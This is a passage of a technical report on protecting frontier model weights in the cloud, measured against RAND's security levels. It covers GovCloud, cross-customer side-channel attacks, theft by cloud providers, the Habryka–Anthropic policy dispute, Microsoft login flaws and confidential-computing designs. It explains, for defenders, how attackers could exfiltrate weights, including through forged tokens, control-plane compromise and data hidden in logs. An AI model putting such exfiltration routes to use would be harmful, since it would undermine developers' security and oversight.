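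GovCloud uses separate logins, so none of the roles in the example lab's seven accounts would work there, and the lab would have to build a new set of accounts. Moving only the weight storage account would achieve little, because any server in a standard region that loaded the weights would take them out of the dedicated network. Training, research and inference would have to move too. The lab's website and business software could stay where they are and send customers' text to the model.

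The result resembles the separate organization for weights and creates the same extra work for the lab's four security staff. But a key leaked from the business side of the company gives no access to GovCloud.

The separation has gaps that the lab must cover. Anyone on the internet can reach GovCloud's login and service addresses, so a stolen GovCloud credential works from anywhere unless the lab restricts it. Every GovCloud account is also tied to a standard AWS account, which handles its billing and is the only place to see its usage reports. An intruder in that standard account could learn, for example, how many accelerators the lab runs, but could not log in to them.

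AWS's Secret and Top Secret regions go further, but they are for classified US government work, so a commercial lab can't choose one as an upgrade. A lab would also struggle to serve the public from a network with no internet connection. AWS's 2026 announcements of B200 and B300 machines don't mention any classified region, although AWS may not publicize everything it installs there.

### Evidence of leaks between customers

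RAND's rule against shared machines addresses the risk that one customer could read another's data. A program called a hypervisor divides each physical machine into virtual machines and keeps them apart. Researchers have known since 2018 that processor flaws can undermine this separation, but *Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar et al., 2026) was the first paper to report a realistic attack on a working public cloud.

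VUSec, a research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, combined two old flaws in an attack named L1TF Reloaded. One flaw, L1TF, affects Intel processors and came to light in January 2018. Experts considered the other, a weak form of a related flaw called Spectre, harmless by itself. Providers had defenses against L1TF, but the combination got past them. The researchers ran the attack from a rented virtual machine on Google Cloud. They could see which other customers were on the same physical machine and what programs they were running, and could obtain the encryption key of a web server. Obtaining such a key took 15 hours on average, under noisy conditions and without detailed knowledge of the system.

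VUSec concluded in its disclosure report that the flaw put customer data at direct risk on Google's cloud, but on AWS it weakened the system's security without directly endangering customer data. The researchers obtained only non-sensitive information about the AWS host machine, according to SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities*. The same hardware flaw can therefore have different effects on two clouds, depending on how each provider builds its hypervisor.

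Both companies fixed their hypervisors and planned further improvements, according to Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025). Google paid the team more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud program had given. VUSec credited both companies with actively enabling the research and argued that providers with closed security policies probably put their users at greater risk. Differences between clouds in the public record may therefore partly reflect which providers allow such research.

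An attack of this kind threatens the lab's short secrets, such as the 32-byte data key for a weight file or the deployment pipeline's credentials, more than the weights themselves. At 10 KB per second, a rate invented for illustration, it would take more than nine months to copy 250 GB, the size of the lab's model at four bits per weight. The weights on a running inference server also sit mainly in accelerator memory, while L1TF affects the CPU. A thief with the data key would still need the encrypted file, but the pipeline's credentials might be enough to get both the key and the file.

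Software written for AI chips can fail in a similar way. Many AI jobs run in containers, which keep programs apart on one machine but share more of its software than virtual machines do. In July 2025 the security company Wiz reported a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to NVIDIA's chips. The flaw let a program escape its container. Sara Ann Brackett's brief for the Atlantic Council (2026) uses the case to show that a flaw in popular software can affect customers of every provider. Such an escape is most serious when a service runs several customers' containers on one machine.

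A third kind of failure can occur without a shared machine. RAND's examples of supply chain attacks include ChaosDB, a flaw that Wiz found in a Microsoft database service in 2021. The flaw exposed customers' databases to other customers through the service itself.

The public record probably understates how often isolation fails. Brackett notes that cloud providers don't fully disclose flaws they can fix without their customers' help. In 2024 Microsoft and Google said they would publish identifiers for critical flaws of this kind, but each company decides which flaws are critical. A lab therefore can't infer much from the small number of known cases.

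### What whole machines remove

Renting whole machines works well against attacks like L1TF Reloaded. The attacker has to run a program on the same physical machine as the target, and other cloud customers can't run programs on a machine that serves only the lab.

AWS already limits this risk on shared machines. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that a virtual machine normally keeps its own processor cores for as long as it runs, and never shares the small, fast caches that most attacks of this kind have targeted. Smaller virtual machines may still share a larger cache, and AWS's cheapest "burstable" types don't get their own cores. L1TF Reloaded also showed that researchers can find new uses for flaws that people thought were under control. A dedicated server protects against future discoveries of this kind too, as long as the attack depends on sharing a machine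 with another customer.

Renting a whole machine protects less against a container escape. If the lab runs a researcher's experiment in one container and the model in another, a flaw like the one in NVIDIA's toolkit could let the experiment reach the weights, even if no other customer uses the machine. RAND's wording covers this case because it bars sharing the machine with less secure uses as well as with other organizations. The lab should therefore run the two on different machines, preferably in different accounts.

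Renting whole machines doesn't protect against a flaw like ChaosDB. The storage service, key management service and permission system still handle requests from many customers, and an attacker who breaks one of them doesn't need to share a machine with the lab. The provider's staff and control plane also remain risks.

Storage is the hardest part to make exclusive. AWS's ordinary storage service keeps many customers' files, so under a strict reading of RAND, the encrypted weights are on shared devices, even in GovCloud. The lab can encrypt the weights on its own machines before uploading them, and argue that encrypted files without a key are not weights in any useful sense. Or it can keep the files on the local drives of several dedicated servers, which means maintaining its own storage software and guarding extra copies in case a drive fails. The first option seems better for a small team.

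### The case for staying in a standard region

AWS says in its FAQ that GovCloud offers "the same high level of security as other AWS Regions". In an older guide to choosing between GovCloud and standard regions, AWS recommended standard regions to customers with no specific requirement that GovCloud meets, because new services often reach those regions first. AWS has an obvious reason not to call its standard regions less secure, but the differences it lists mostly concern regulation, staffing and separation.

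How much those differences matter depends on whether the OC3 attacker is a criminal group or an insider. The separate logins prevent a criminal group from reusing a credential stolen from the rest of the company, but a separate organization with its own login system in a standard region provides much the same protection. Neither arrangement stops an insider whose job requires access to the weights.

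GovCloud's restriction on customers makes it harder for an attacker to rent a machine next to the lab's. Almost anyone with a payment card can become a customer in a standard region, but in GovCloud the attacker would have to pass the sign-up check or break into an existing customer's account. A group with OC3's budget might manage either. The restriction also helps less if the lab already rents whole machines, because that removes the main advantage an attacker would get from renting nearby.

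Limiting provider staff to Americans helps mainly against foreign governments, which may find it easier to recruit or pressure their own citizens. It helps less against criminals, who can bribe Americans too. Brackett also points out that a data center's location doesn't protect it from badly configured permissions, out-of-date container software or a compromised supplier. Most of the lab's likely mistakes would be just as harmful in GovCloud.

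The best argument for moving to GovCloud is that it might delay attacks through flaws that nobody has found yet. RAND tells developers to assume at SL3 that attackers may have zero-days, and AI has probably made these easier to find since 2024. Suppose a criminal group discovers a flaw in the storage service that lets any customer read another's files. In a standard region, the group can use it against the lab immediately. If GovCloud runs the same software, it has the same flaw, but the group first needs an account there. That extra step might give AWS time to fix the problem. Nobody can say how large this benefit is, and encrypting the weights before upload would also protect them from this flaw.

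GovCloud can also help with other parts of RAND's list. At SL3, RAND asks developers to follow NIST SP 800-171, a US standard for contractors that handle sensitive government information, and eventually the top level of the US Defense Department's CMMC certification. AWS recommends GovCloud to customers who need to meet CMMC. The lab could apply the same practices outside GovCloud, but it would have to gather more of the compliance evidence itself.

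Since RAND accepts other ways of reaching the same goal, the lab can argue for a substitute. The experts' disagreement over the details of SL3 only slightly strengthens that argument, because RAND doesn't say whether GovCloud was one of the disputed measures.

A lab can't meet the measure by calling its own private network in a standard region "dedicated to sensitive data", even if the network holds nothing but weights. Every AWS customer can set up such a network, and RAND says that standard AWS doesn't qualify. The lab has to admit that it misses the measure as written and then explain what else achieves the same goal.

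RAND doesn't state the benchmark's goal. If the goal is to separate the weights from ordinary customers and stolen company logins, the lab can come close by using a separate cloud organization on machines it shares with no other customer. If RAND also wanted the region limited to approved customers and the provider's staff restricted, nothing the lab can configure in a standard region will substitute for those controls.

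### What the example lab has to buy

The next table lists the purchases for the two measures. The last column is a judgment about OC3 attackers and does not come from RAND.

| Purchase | Does the SL3 list require it? | Does stopping an OC3 attacker require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 eight-chip machines for the copies of the model | Yes | Probably, and the model needs them anyway |
| Separate machines for research experiments | Yes | Yes, because experiments run untested code |
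| Dedicated Instances for small servers that hold keys or control access to the weights | Yes | Probably |
| A single-tenant HSM, or an external key store on reserved hardware | Yes | Probably not |
| Encryption on the lab's own machines before upload | On a strict reading | Helpful, but probably not essential |
| A new set of accounts in GovCloud | Yes, unless the lab can defend a substitute | Probably not, if the lab has the machines above and separate logins for the weights |

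The list and the attacker test give the same result for most of the machines. Their results differ most for GovCloud, which is also the most disruptive purchase for the lab. With four people in security, the lab would probably gain more against OC3 by first buying dedicated hardware for its small servers and building the output-rate limits that SL3 also requires. If it moved to GovCloud before those limits existed, an insider could copy the weights as easily as before.

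A lab that is only now choosing where to build should instead lean toward GovCloud. It has no existing accounts to move, suitable chips are available there, and one set of accounts in GovCloud is not much harder to run than one in a standard region. If eligible, the lab can meet the measure as written for much less than the example lab would pay, though it would still need whole machines.

The case for GovCloud is also stronger for a lab that expects to be targeted by foreign intelligence services, since GovCloud's limits on staff and customers are aimed more at those services than at criminals. But those attackers belong to OC4 or OC5, and an ordinary GovCloud account doesn't provide the separate room that SL4 requires.

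## The cloud provider as a possible attacker or point of failure

Dedicated machines and government regions keep other customers away from the weights, but the provider still runs the machines, the region and the systems that control both. The example lab allows only its inference role to read the weight store, but this restriction works only if AWS's software enforces it on every request. Key policies, organization policies and the retention lock on the logs also depend on AWS's systems doing what the lab has configured.

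Someone with enough authority at the cloud provider could make the permission system approve a request that the lab never allowed, and the storage service would return readable weights. That person could also keep the request out of the log, so the retention lock would preserve an incomplete record. Copying an inference server's memory after it has loaded the weights might be even simpler. The lab would probably see nothing unusual from inside its seven accounts.

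An external key store doesn't remove this risk. Whenever an inference server starts, the lab's own system approves decryption and the provider's storage service receives the data key. A dishonest provider could keep that key and decrypt the file later. If the lab instead encrypts the weights on its rented machines, the data key is in the memory of a computer the provider owns.

The risk depends on who the attacker is. A corrupt engineer has to get past the provider's internal controls, while the provider's executives can order people to change those controls. Outsiders may also find a flaw in the control plane that they can exploit without help from anyone at the provider.

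### Habryka's argument about Claude

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy by running its Claude models in other companies' data centers. He set out the case in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). The policy in force was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The argument has five steps:

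1. Anthropic had committed to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights of its ASL-3 models. It listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers in scope, along with hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organizations and others.
2. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies backed a theft, its espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines running Claude.
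4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably not meeting its commitment.

Habryka inferred the locations from the regions where each provider offered Claude. This may overstate the number of sites, since a provider can accept a request in one region and run the model in another, but the argument holds even if there is only one site. Anthropic has since confirmed that all three providers offer Claude.

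He thought it quite unlikely that Anthropic had cameras on the machines or tamper-proof records of who approached them. Even with cameras, Anthropic would have to trust the provider about which machines they covered. He suggested that a team could alter the access records or redirect a new Claude server to a different machine. His case for the extraction relied on the general difficulty of protecting a computer from someone who can open it. He also cited an Anthropic paper on the protections that data centers would need, most of which were not yet standard practice.

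Habryka added, with much less confidence, that Anthropic's new partnership with Microsoft might expose the weights to many attackers weaker than states, because he understood Microsoft's data centers to be less secure than the others. He objected that Anthropic's practice seemed incompatible with its written policy, though he did not consider the hosting especially reckless.

### Anthropic's replies

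Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models, including in clouds. He said it had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named, and agreed that an exception would have been a violation. He could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether he was confident that no provider could extract the weights, even with executive support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that a May 2025 change to the policy addressed the concern, and added some comments off the record.

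Habryka was asking about the attacker test, but Clinton's first reply addresses the list test. Applying the same protections everywhere does not answer Habryka's question, because the provider's own systems enforce some of those protections, such as rules on where weights may be stored.

The May 2025 change excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the ASL-3 commitment. The policy defined them as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, thought the change mattered because he counted the relevant people at the providers as insiders, and so considered theft by them out of scope. He cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and argued that people with authorized access are hard to defend against for similar reasons wherever they work.

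Karnofsky also doubted that the threat was real. He did not think the providers had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. At Claude's level of capability, he mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists. He thought security that stopped most opportunistic attackers would contain the threat from them.

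Habryka answered that readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He had discussed the question with roughly 5 to 15 people and was confident that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. He argued that under that reading, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the head of a rival company without breaching its policy. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100.

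The size of the group matters a lot if each member could act alone. If each person had a 0.1 percent chance per year of stealing the weights, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10 percent a year with 100 people and 92 percent with 2,500. The 0.1 percent is invented, and providers design their systems so that no employee can act alone, but the calculation shows why Habryka objected to leaving the definition vague.

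Karnofsky disputed the count. He expected the partner companies to have fewer insiders than Anthropic, because he did not think thousands of the partners' staff had authorized access to the weights. He had used "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorized to access the weights, and he wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to systems instead.

This clarification weakened Karnofsky's case. As Habryka pointed out in his rejoinder, if insiders are only the people authorized to access the weights, a data center executive without that authorization is not an excluded insider, and the commitment against corporate espionage applies again. Karnofsky still argued that such people would probably find it quite difficult to take the weights, though he was not personally confident of that. By then the two were disagreeing about how well the providers' technical controls work, and neither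 had public evidence to settle the question.

Anthropic could also have argued that its policy excluded Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but neither Clinton nor Karnofsky did so in the public discussion. The policy's exclusions included about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks using zero-days, and these companies could plausibly be among them. Habryka objected that the theft would not require zero-days, but the exclusion depended on a group's capabilities, not the method it used. His other objection is stronger, because counting these companies makes it hard to keep the list to about ten.

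### How likely is theft by a provider?

Habryka himself thought such a theft unlikely, though his figures are personal guesses. He gave a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. That year ended in November 2026, but the forecast is hard to check because a successful theft might remain secret. He was also 75 percent confident that a neutral third party would prefer his reading of the policy.

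In a Twitter exchange, he described a case in which theft might pay. Suppose 30 percent of Microsoft's value depends on having the best model, stealing weights would raise its chance of having that model by 10 percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is 10 percent. The expected gain is 3 percent of the company's value (0.30 × 0.10), so theft would pay only if getting caught cost Microsoft less than 30 percent of its value. Max Hodak replied that the theft would almost certainly be a felony and could send executives to prison, and that the damage to the company would far exceed any gain.

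Hodak's reply is persuasive for the near term, especially since the executives who risked prison would receive only a small part of the gain. But it depends on the chance of getting caught, which a provider that controls the logs has unusual power to reduce. The gain would also grow if leadership in AI came to determine more of these companies' value.

### Anthropic's policy after the dispute

Karnofsky said he would press for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, does not list the attackers in scope or define insiders. The company now plans to keep its protections at least as robust as ASL-3 and to describe them in regular risk reports.

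Those reports leave the same ambiguity. In February 2026 Anthropic listed corporate espionage as in scope and still excluded sophisticated insiders, but in its account of weight security it did not say whether the providers' staff belonged to either group. It did include physical attacks and the compromise of cloud infrastructure among six categories of attack it considers. The August report kept the same scope, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic also acknowledged in the August report that new computing capacity was coming online at providers with uneven security maturity. Protection may therefore vary between providers even if Anthropic sets the same requirements everywhere, as Clinton described.

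The history of the May 2025 change gives each side some support. One of Anthropic's reasons was that the "relatively small number of employees" capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk, which suggests that it was thinking of its own staff. Anthropic (2026) also calls the change a minor revision, which would be odd if the change removed three of the world's largest technology companies from the list of threats. But Anthropic's other reason fits Karnofsky's account. Anthropic was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely to result from a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, than from theft.

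The current policy also recommends that developers whose AI can automate research defend against the strongest attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies bound by such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI as well as host it, so this exemption could one day cover them. The exemption makes sense for a policy about catastrophic harm, since a thief that follows strict safety rules is less dangerous. It would not help a lab reach a RAND level, because those levels depend only on whether the attacker gets the weights.

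Anthropic no longer makes the specific promise that Habryka said it had broken, which largely ends the argument over compliance. It is still unclear whether a cloud provider could take the weights.

### When outsiders break the control plane

The best-documented failures involve outsiders who deceived a provider's systems. In 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign logins for consumer accounts. The key let the group forge logins to those accounts, and a separate flaw made Microsoft's business email accept the forged logins too. The group broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone.

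The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of errors at Microsoft. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. The company could not establish how the group had obtained the key.

Separate accounts would not have protected the victims, since a forged login works wherever the service trusts the signature. This theft reached email, not stored weights, but an attacker with an equivalent key for a cloud's control plane could log in as the example lab's inference role, however many other accounts the lab had. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had detailed email logs and had written its own alert for unusual access. The lab's logging account could help it detect an intrusion in the same way, as long as the attacker has deceived the provider and the provider is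 not itself hiding anything.

The second case needed far fewer people. In July 2025 the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, the Microsoft directory that decides who can log in to Azure. According to Expert Insights' *Critical Entra ID Flaw Allowed Global Admin Impersonation Across All Tenants*, Microsoft's services communicated with each other using undocumented "Actor tokens", which let them impersonate users. An older Microsoft interface didn't properly check which customer's directory a token came from, so Mollema could create a token in his own test directory and use it in someone else's.

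Mollema writes in *One Token to rule them all* (2025) that an attacker could have made any change that a Global Administrator can make, including creating new identities and giving them any permission. The attacker could then have used those identities to get into Azure. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the official record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity of 10. The attack required no existing access to the victim's systems and no mistake by the victim.

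Microsoft fixed the flaw on July 17, three days after Mollema reported it, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Microsoft Entra ID Vulnerability*. It published the official record on September 4 and told customers they did not need to do anything. Expert Insights reports no indication that anyone exploited the flaw, but this is limited reassurance because an attacker could have broken into a directory without leaving a trace, according to SecurityWeek.

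If the example lab had been on Azure, its seven subscriptions would have shared one directory, and the attacker could have taken over all of them, including the one with the keys. A separate organization with its own directory would have had the same flaw. SecurityWeek notes that Microsoft's national clouds may have been an exception, which is some evidence that separately run government regions reduce this risk.

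A lab on AWS could have been exposed too. Many companies use their Microsoft directory as the single login system for everything, including AWS. An attacker who took over the directory could have logged in to AWS as one of the lab's administrators. Giving the administrators of the root account, the keys and the weights separate logins that did not depend on Microsoft's directory would have prevented this.

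For SL3, the Entra flaw is more worrying than the Storm-0558 theft. RAND places state-linked groups like Storm-0558 above OC3, but a single researcher found the Entra flaw, and RAND's OC3 group has ten experienced professionals. Before July 2025, a lab on Azure could have implemented every SL3 measure it controlled and still lost its weights to a criminal group that found the flaw first.

### How providers restrict their own staff

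Providers also have to protect customers from the providers' own employees. AWS's servers use a design called Nitro, which moves networking, storage and security functions onto separate hardware and leaves only a small hypervisor on the main processor. AWS says that its staff cannot log in to these servers and maintain them through a limited set of logged commands that give no access to customer data.

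The security company NCC Group reviewed this design for AWS and published its findings in 2023. It found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims and no indication that an employee could get such access to any host. This is better evidence than a provider's word alone, but it covers only part of the problem:

- NCC Group reviewed the architecture of Nitro. The permission system, the storage service and the key management service are separate systems, and a false approval from any of them could still release the weights.
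- The claims concern logins, maintenance commands and the software on the machines. They don't show what would happen if someone opened a server and attached equipment to it.
- The review is from 2023, before AWS offered B200 machines, and customers rely on AWS to keep following the design.

Someone replied to Habryka by bringing up Nitro and pointing out that standing next to a server doesn't give a person access to its data. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of successful attacks. He thought a mildly sophisticated team could extract the weights from a typical machine running Claude.

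Nitro protects well against one dishonest engineer, who would have to defeat both the technical restrictions and the provider's internal checks. It offers much less protection in Habryka's scenario, because executives can direct the people who write, approve and install the software. Confidential computing is meant to reduce that second risk.

Google Cloud and Azure give customers some oversight of staff access. Google's Access Transparency logs what its staff do with customer content, and its Access Approval requires staff to get the customer's permission first. Azure's Customer Lockbox lets a customer approve or reject a Microsoft engineer's request to see its data. Both approval features have exceptions for emergencies and legal demands, and Google's also exempts its automated systems. These tools would help the lab notice careless or improper access by individual staff. But the provider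 produces the logs and enforces the approvals, so the tools can't stop a provider that decides to bypass them.

### RAND's rules on third parties and suppliers

At SL3, RAND bars third-party services from accessing the weights. This ban presumably doesn't cover a cloud provider that only rents out the machines, but it may well apply when a developer sells its model through the provider's own AI service. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS copies the developer's model into accounts that AWS owns and the developer cannot enter, so none of the example lab's seven accounts would protect that copy.

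Selling through Bedrock also resembles RAND's fifth setting, in which a lab gives its weights to other organizations to run on their own premises. AWS says it designed Bedrock's newer inference software to deny AWS operators access. A lab could use this to argue that it has reached the same goal in another way, but a lab that wants to meet the measure as written should run the model in its own accounts.

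The SL3 rule that suppliers need security comparable to the lab's own is easier to apply, because it clearly covers a cloud provider. AWS almost certainly has better security than a lab with four security staff, so it probably passes. But the lab can't inspect most of AWS's security and has to rely on outside reviews such as NCC Group's.

Smaller suppliers are more likely to fail than the cloud provider. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, according to ai.rud.is. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview and other models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. Separate accounts can keep such a key from opening the weight files, but they can't stop someone from using the models with it. Anthropic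 has not published which barrier protected the weights in this case.

RAND doesn't clearly settle whether provider staff count as insiders. A participant in the Habryka discussion searched the 2024 report and found that RAND gives company employees as an example of insider threats at SL3, which implies there are others. Almost everywhere else, RAND mentions only employees.

Under the attacker test, a single provider engineer closely resembles the OC3 insider. An espionage team with executive backing exceeds OC3 because it is a professional team with an insider's access and the provider's own infrastructure. A lab that can't stop such a team could therefore still reasonably claim SL3, though it should state that limit openly.

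The table gives a judgment of how far the lab's main options help against each threat.

| Threat | More accounts with the same provider | Separate logins for weight administrators | Outside key system that checks the lab's own schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the company's login directory | Little help | Strong, if another system runs the logins | Protects stored weights if its administrators also log in separately |
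| Stolen key that signs the cloud's own logins | Little help | Little help | Can refuse to decrypt when no server is due to start |
| One dishonest provider engineer | Little help | None | Some help for stored weights, none for weights in memory |
| Provider's executives | None | None | None once a server has loaded the weights |

Separate logins are the cheapest of these options and would have protected an AWS-based lab from the Entra flaw, so the example lab should start with them. It should also run its 40 copies in as few data centers as its customers' needs allow, because each additional one puts readable weights within reach of more people whom the lab did not hire and cannot supervise.

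## SL4 and SL5: separate facilities, confidential computing and isolated networks

The attacker at SL4 is typically an intelligence agency or a state-backed group. RAND wants a lab facing such an attacker to keep its weights only in protected, physically separate machines, rooms or data centers with a few managed connections to the outside. RAND suspects that this is "not feasible with standard service from cloud providers" but considers a "more boutique service" possible. The lab has to work out from the SL4 list what that service would include.

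### What a provider would have to sell at SL4

A lab can draw the boundary of its protected setup around one machine or around a whole data center. The limits on communication apply at the boundary, so machines inside it can exchange data at full speed. For inference, the example lab could draw a separate boundary around each of its 40 machines, because each holds a complete copy of the model. A large training run needs many machines in constant contact, so the boundary would have to go around all of them. If it went around the whole data center, even the link to the lab's own offices would count as an outside connection.

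The first two columns of the table follow RAND, and the last is a judgment.

| SL4 measure | What it involves | Could a provider sell it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate room | No untrusted equipment inside, no view through a window, no thin wall next to an untrusted space | Yes, as a private room or a leased building |
| Output limit in hardware | For example, cables that can't carry more than the permitted rate | Yes, but not as part of ordinary cloud networking |
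| Simple devices on every outside connection | Chips built or configured for one task, which pass on requests to use or fine-tune the model and can't run other code | Only as a custom job |
| Logs that nobody can edit | A data diode, which physically carries data in one direction, leading to a separate offline network | Yes, as an addition to a private room |
| Guarded entrances | No one person, or pair of people, can enter without further approval | Yes |
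| Source-code audits of all hardware | Includes accelerators and network cards, which RAND calls a particularly large gap | No, because the chip makers would have to cooperate |

A provider could therefore supply most of the physical measures to a large enough customer. The provider's control plane is a bigger obstacle. It sends commands to ordinary cloud machines over the network, and can copy their disks or change their connections. At SL4, that link would have to go through a simple device that rejects such commands. The provider would have to either run a separate control plane inside the protected setup or hand over the machines without one. The first option is realistic, because Google already sells an edition of its cloud that runs in a customer's building without a connection to Google.

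RAND also wants a clear policy at SL4 that third parties never get access to the weights or the protected setup. Taken literally, this would stop a provider's technician from entering the room to replace a failed accelerator. The lab would have to maintain the machines itself, while the provider supplied the building, power and cooling. This arrangement, known as colocation, is probably the most promising form of RAND's boutique service, but it leaves the lab to do much of the work that customers pay a cloud provider for.

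A hardware limit on output still works when an attacker controls all the software. For example, a serial link fixed at 9,600 bits per second can carry only about 30 GB a year, or 3 percent of the example lab's weights.

The one-way link for logs stops an intruder from editing old records, but it also carries data out of the protected setup, so a malicious program could hide weights in its log entries. The lab should either count this traffic toward the output limit or guard the log network as closely as the weights.

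Some large developers now lease whole data centers, which gives them the separate room and keeps other customers out. But a dedicated building with ordinary network connections and a remote control plane still lacks most of the measures in the table. A lab choosing such a site should negotiate the missing measures before construction, since rerouting every cable in a working data center is hard.

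The lab can start on one SL4 measure in its existing accounts. RAND suggests storing the weights alongside software that keeps trying to copy itself and contact an outside address. If the software ever succeeds, the lab learns of a leak before an attacker finds it.

### Confidential computing, from attestation to decryption

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights in memory even from someone who gets into the room where the machine is kept or takes over the software that manages it. A separate room doesn't protect them in either case. Confidential computing separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Without it, the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory", according to Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes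 a product that uses confidential computing to keep customers' prompts private.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design that uses the same technology to protect weights. In the example lab it would work as follows:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and stores the file where its inference servers can fetch it.
2. A server starts a loader program inside a trusted execution environment. The loader contains no secrets, so anyone may read its code.
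3. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
4. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the loader and the software beneath it. It then signs a report containing the fingerprint and the public key.
5. The lab's key service checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprint matches an approved loader.
6. The key service encrypts the data key for the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back. The host machine passes the message along but can't read it, because only the loader has the private key.
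7. The loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators, which run the model and return its response.

With this design, a thief who steals the inference server's role and uses another computer to request the key fails at step 5. An intruder who controls the host software around the loader can't read the memory inside the environment. But the loader has to process customers' text, and an attacker who finds a flaw in the code that does this may gain control from the inside.

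The protection also has to extend to the accelerators, which are separate chips from the main processor. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, encrypts the links between the processor and the accelerator and among accelerators, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The processor and the accelerator each supply a signed report, and the accelerator releases its session keys only after both reports pass verification. The links among accelerators matter to the example lab because each copy of its model is spread over eight accelerators.

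Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing in April 2026, as elsiejang1 pointed out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Anthropic runs its models on TPUs as well as on Amazon and NVIDIA chips. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so protecting the NVIDIA machines achieves little if the same model also runs on unprotected chips.

The lab should also check who signs the attestation report. AWS designs the Nitro hardware, runs the data centers that contain it and signs the attestation reports for Nitro Enclaves. These enclaves can protect the weights from an intruder in the lab's accounts, but they don't help much against AWS itself, because a dishonest provider could sign a false report.

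RAND accepts confidential computing at SL4 only if the key for the weights never leaves the environment that created it, only audited code runs there, and the environment withstands physical attack. Current products have trouble meeting each of these conditions.

### A key that never leaves the environment

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. The most convenient is the cloud provider's key management service, which may already be able to check attestation reports. But anyone who can edit the key's policy can remove that check and decrypt the weights elsewhere. In the example lab, the three key administrators and the ten people who run the root, the deployment pipeline and the login system could do this. The provider could also bypass the policy.

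The lab could instead run a key service on its own computer outside the cloud, where a stolen cloud login can't change the rules. It would then have to secure the connection, protect the keys and check attestation reports correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that each task can be difficult.

The third place to keep the key is inside the trusted execution environment, and only this satisfies RAND's condition. Some current environments have no permanent storage, so the key service would have to run without interruption and keep the key in encrypted memory. If the service lost power, the lab would lose the key and could no longer decrypt the weights, so it would want several copies of the service in different buildings. Each copy could pass the key to another after checking its attestation report. RAND's condition presumably allows this, since the key would still exist only inside trusted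 environments.

If the lab can't build this yet, it can at least keep its key service offline except when a server needs to start. An inference server that runs for a month needs the key for only a few minutes. At any other time, a thief with a valid login would have no key service to contact.

None of this protects readable copies of the weights made before the lab encrypted them. Training produces such copies unless it also takes place inside a trusted environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training inside one or hardening the training servers and destroying the readable copies as soon as the encrypted version is ready. For the example lab, the readable copies include every checkpoint on a training machine's disk.

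### Only audited code

Attestation proves which program is running but not whether it is safe, so someone has to read the loader's code and make sure it can't output the weights. Someone also has to confirm that the program on the server was built from that code, because an attacker who controls the build system can add a back door after the review. The most reliable check is a reproducible build, in which two teams compile the same code separately and get identical files.

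The lab also has to keep its list of approved loaders short. If it finds a flaw in version 3 and switches its servers to version 4 but leaves version 3 on the list, an attacker can start the old version, exploit the flaw and receive the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this as bringing your own vulnerable enclave ("enclave" is another word for a trusted execution environment).

A lab could audit a small loader, but the software that runs large models is much larger. RAND expects popular machine learning platforms to fail a strict SL4 review because they depend on so much other code. A lab would need to put great effort into securing one or write its own.

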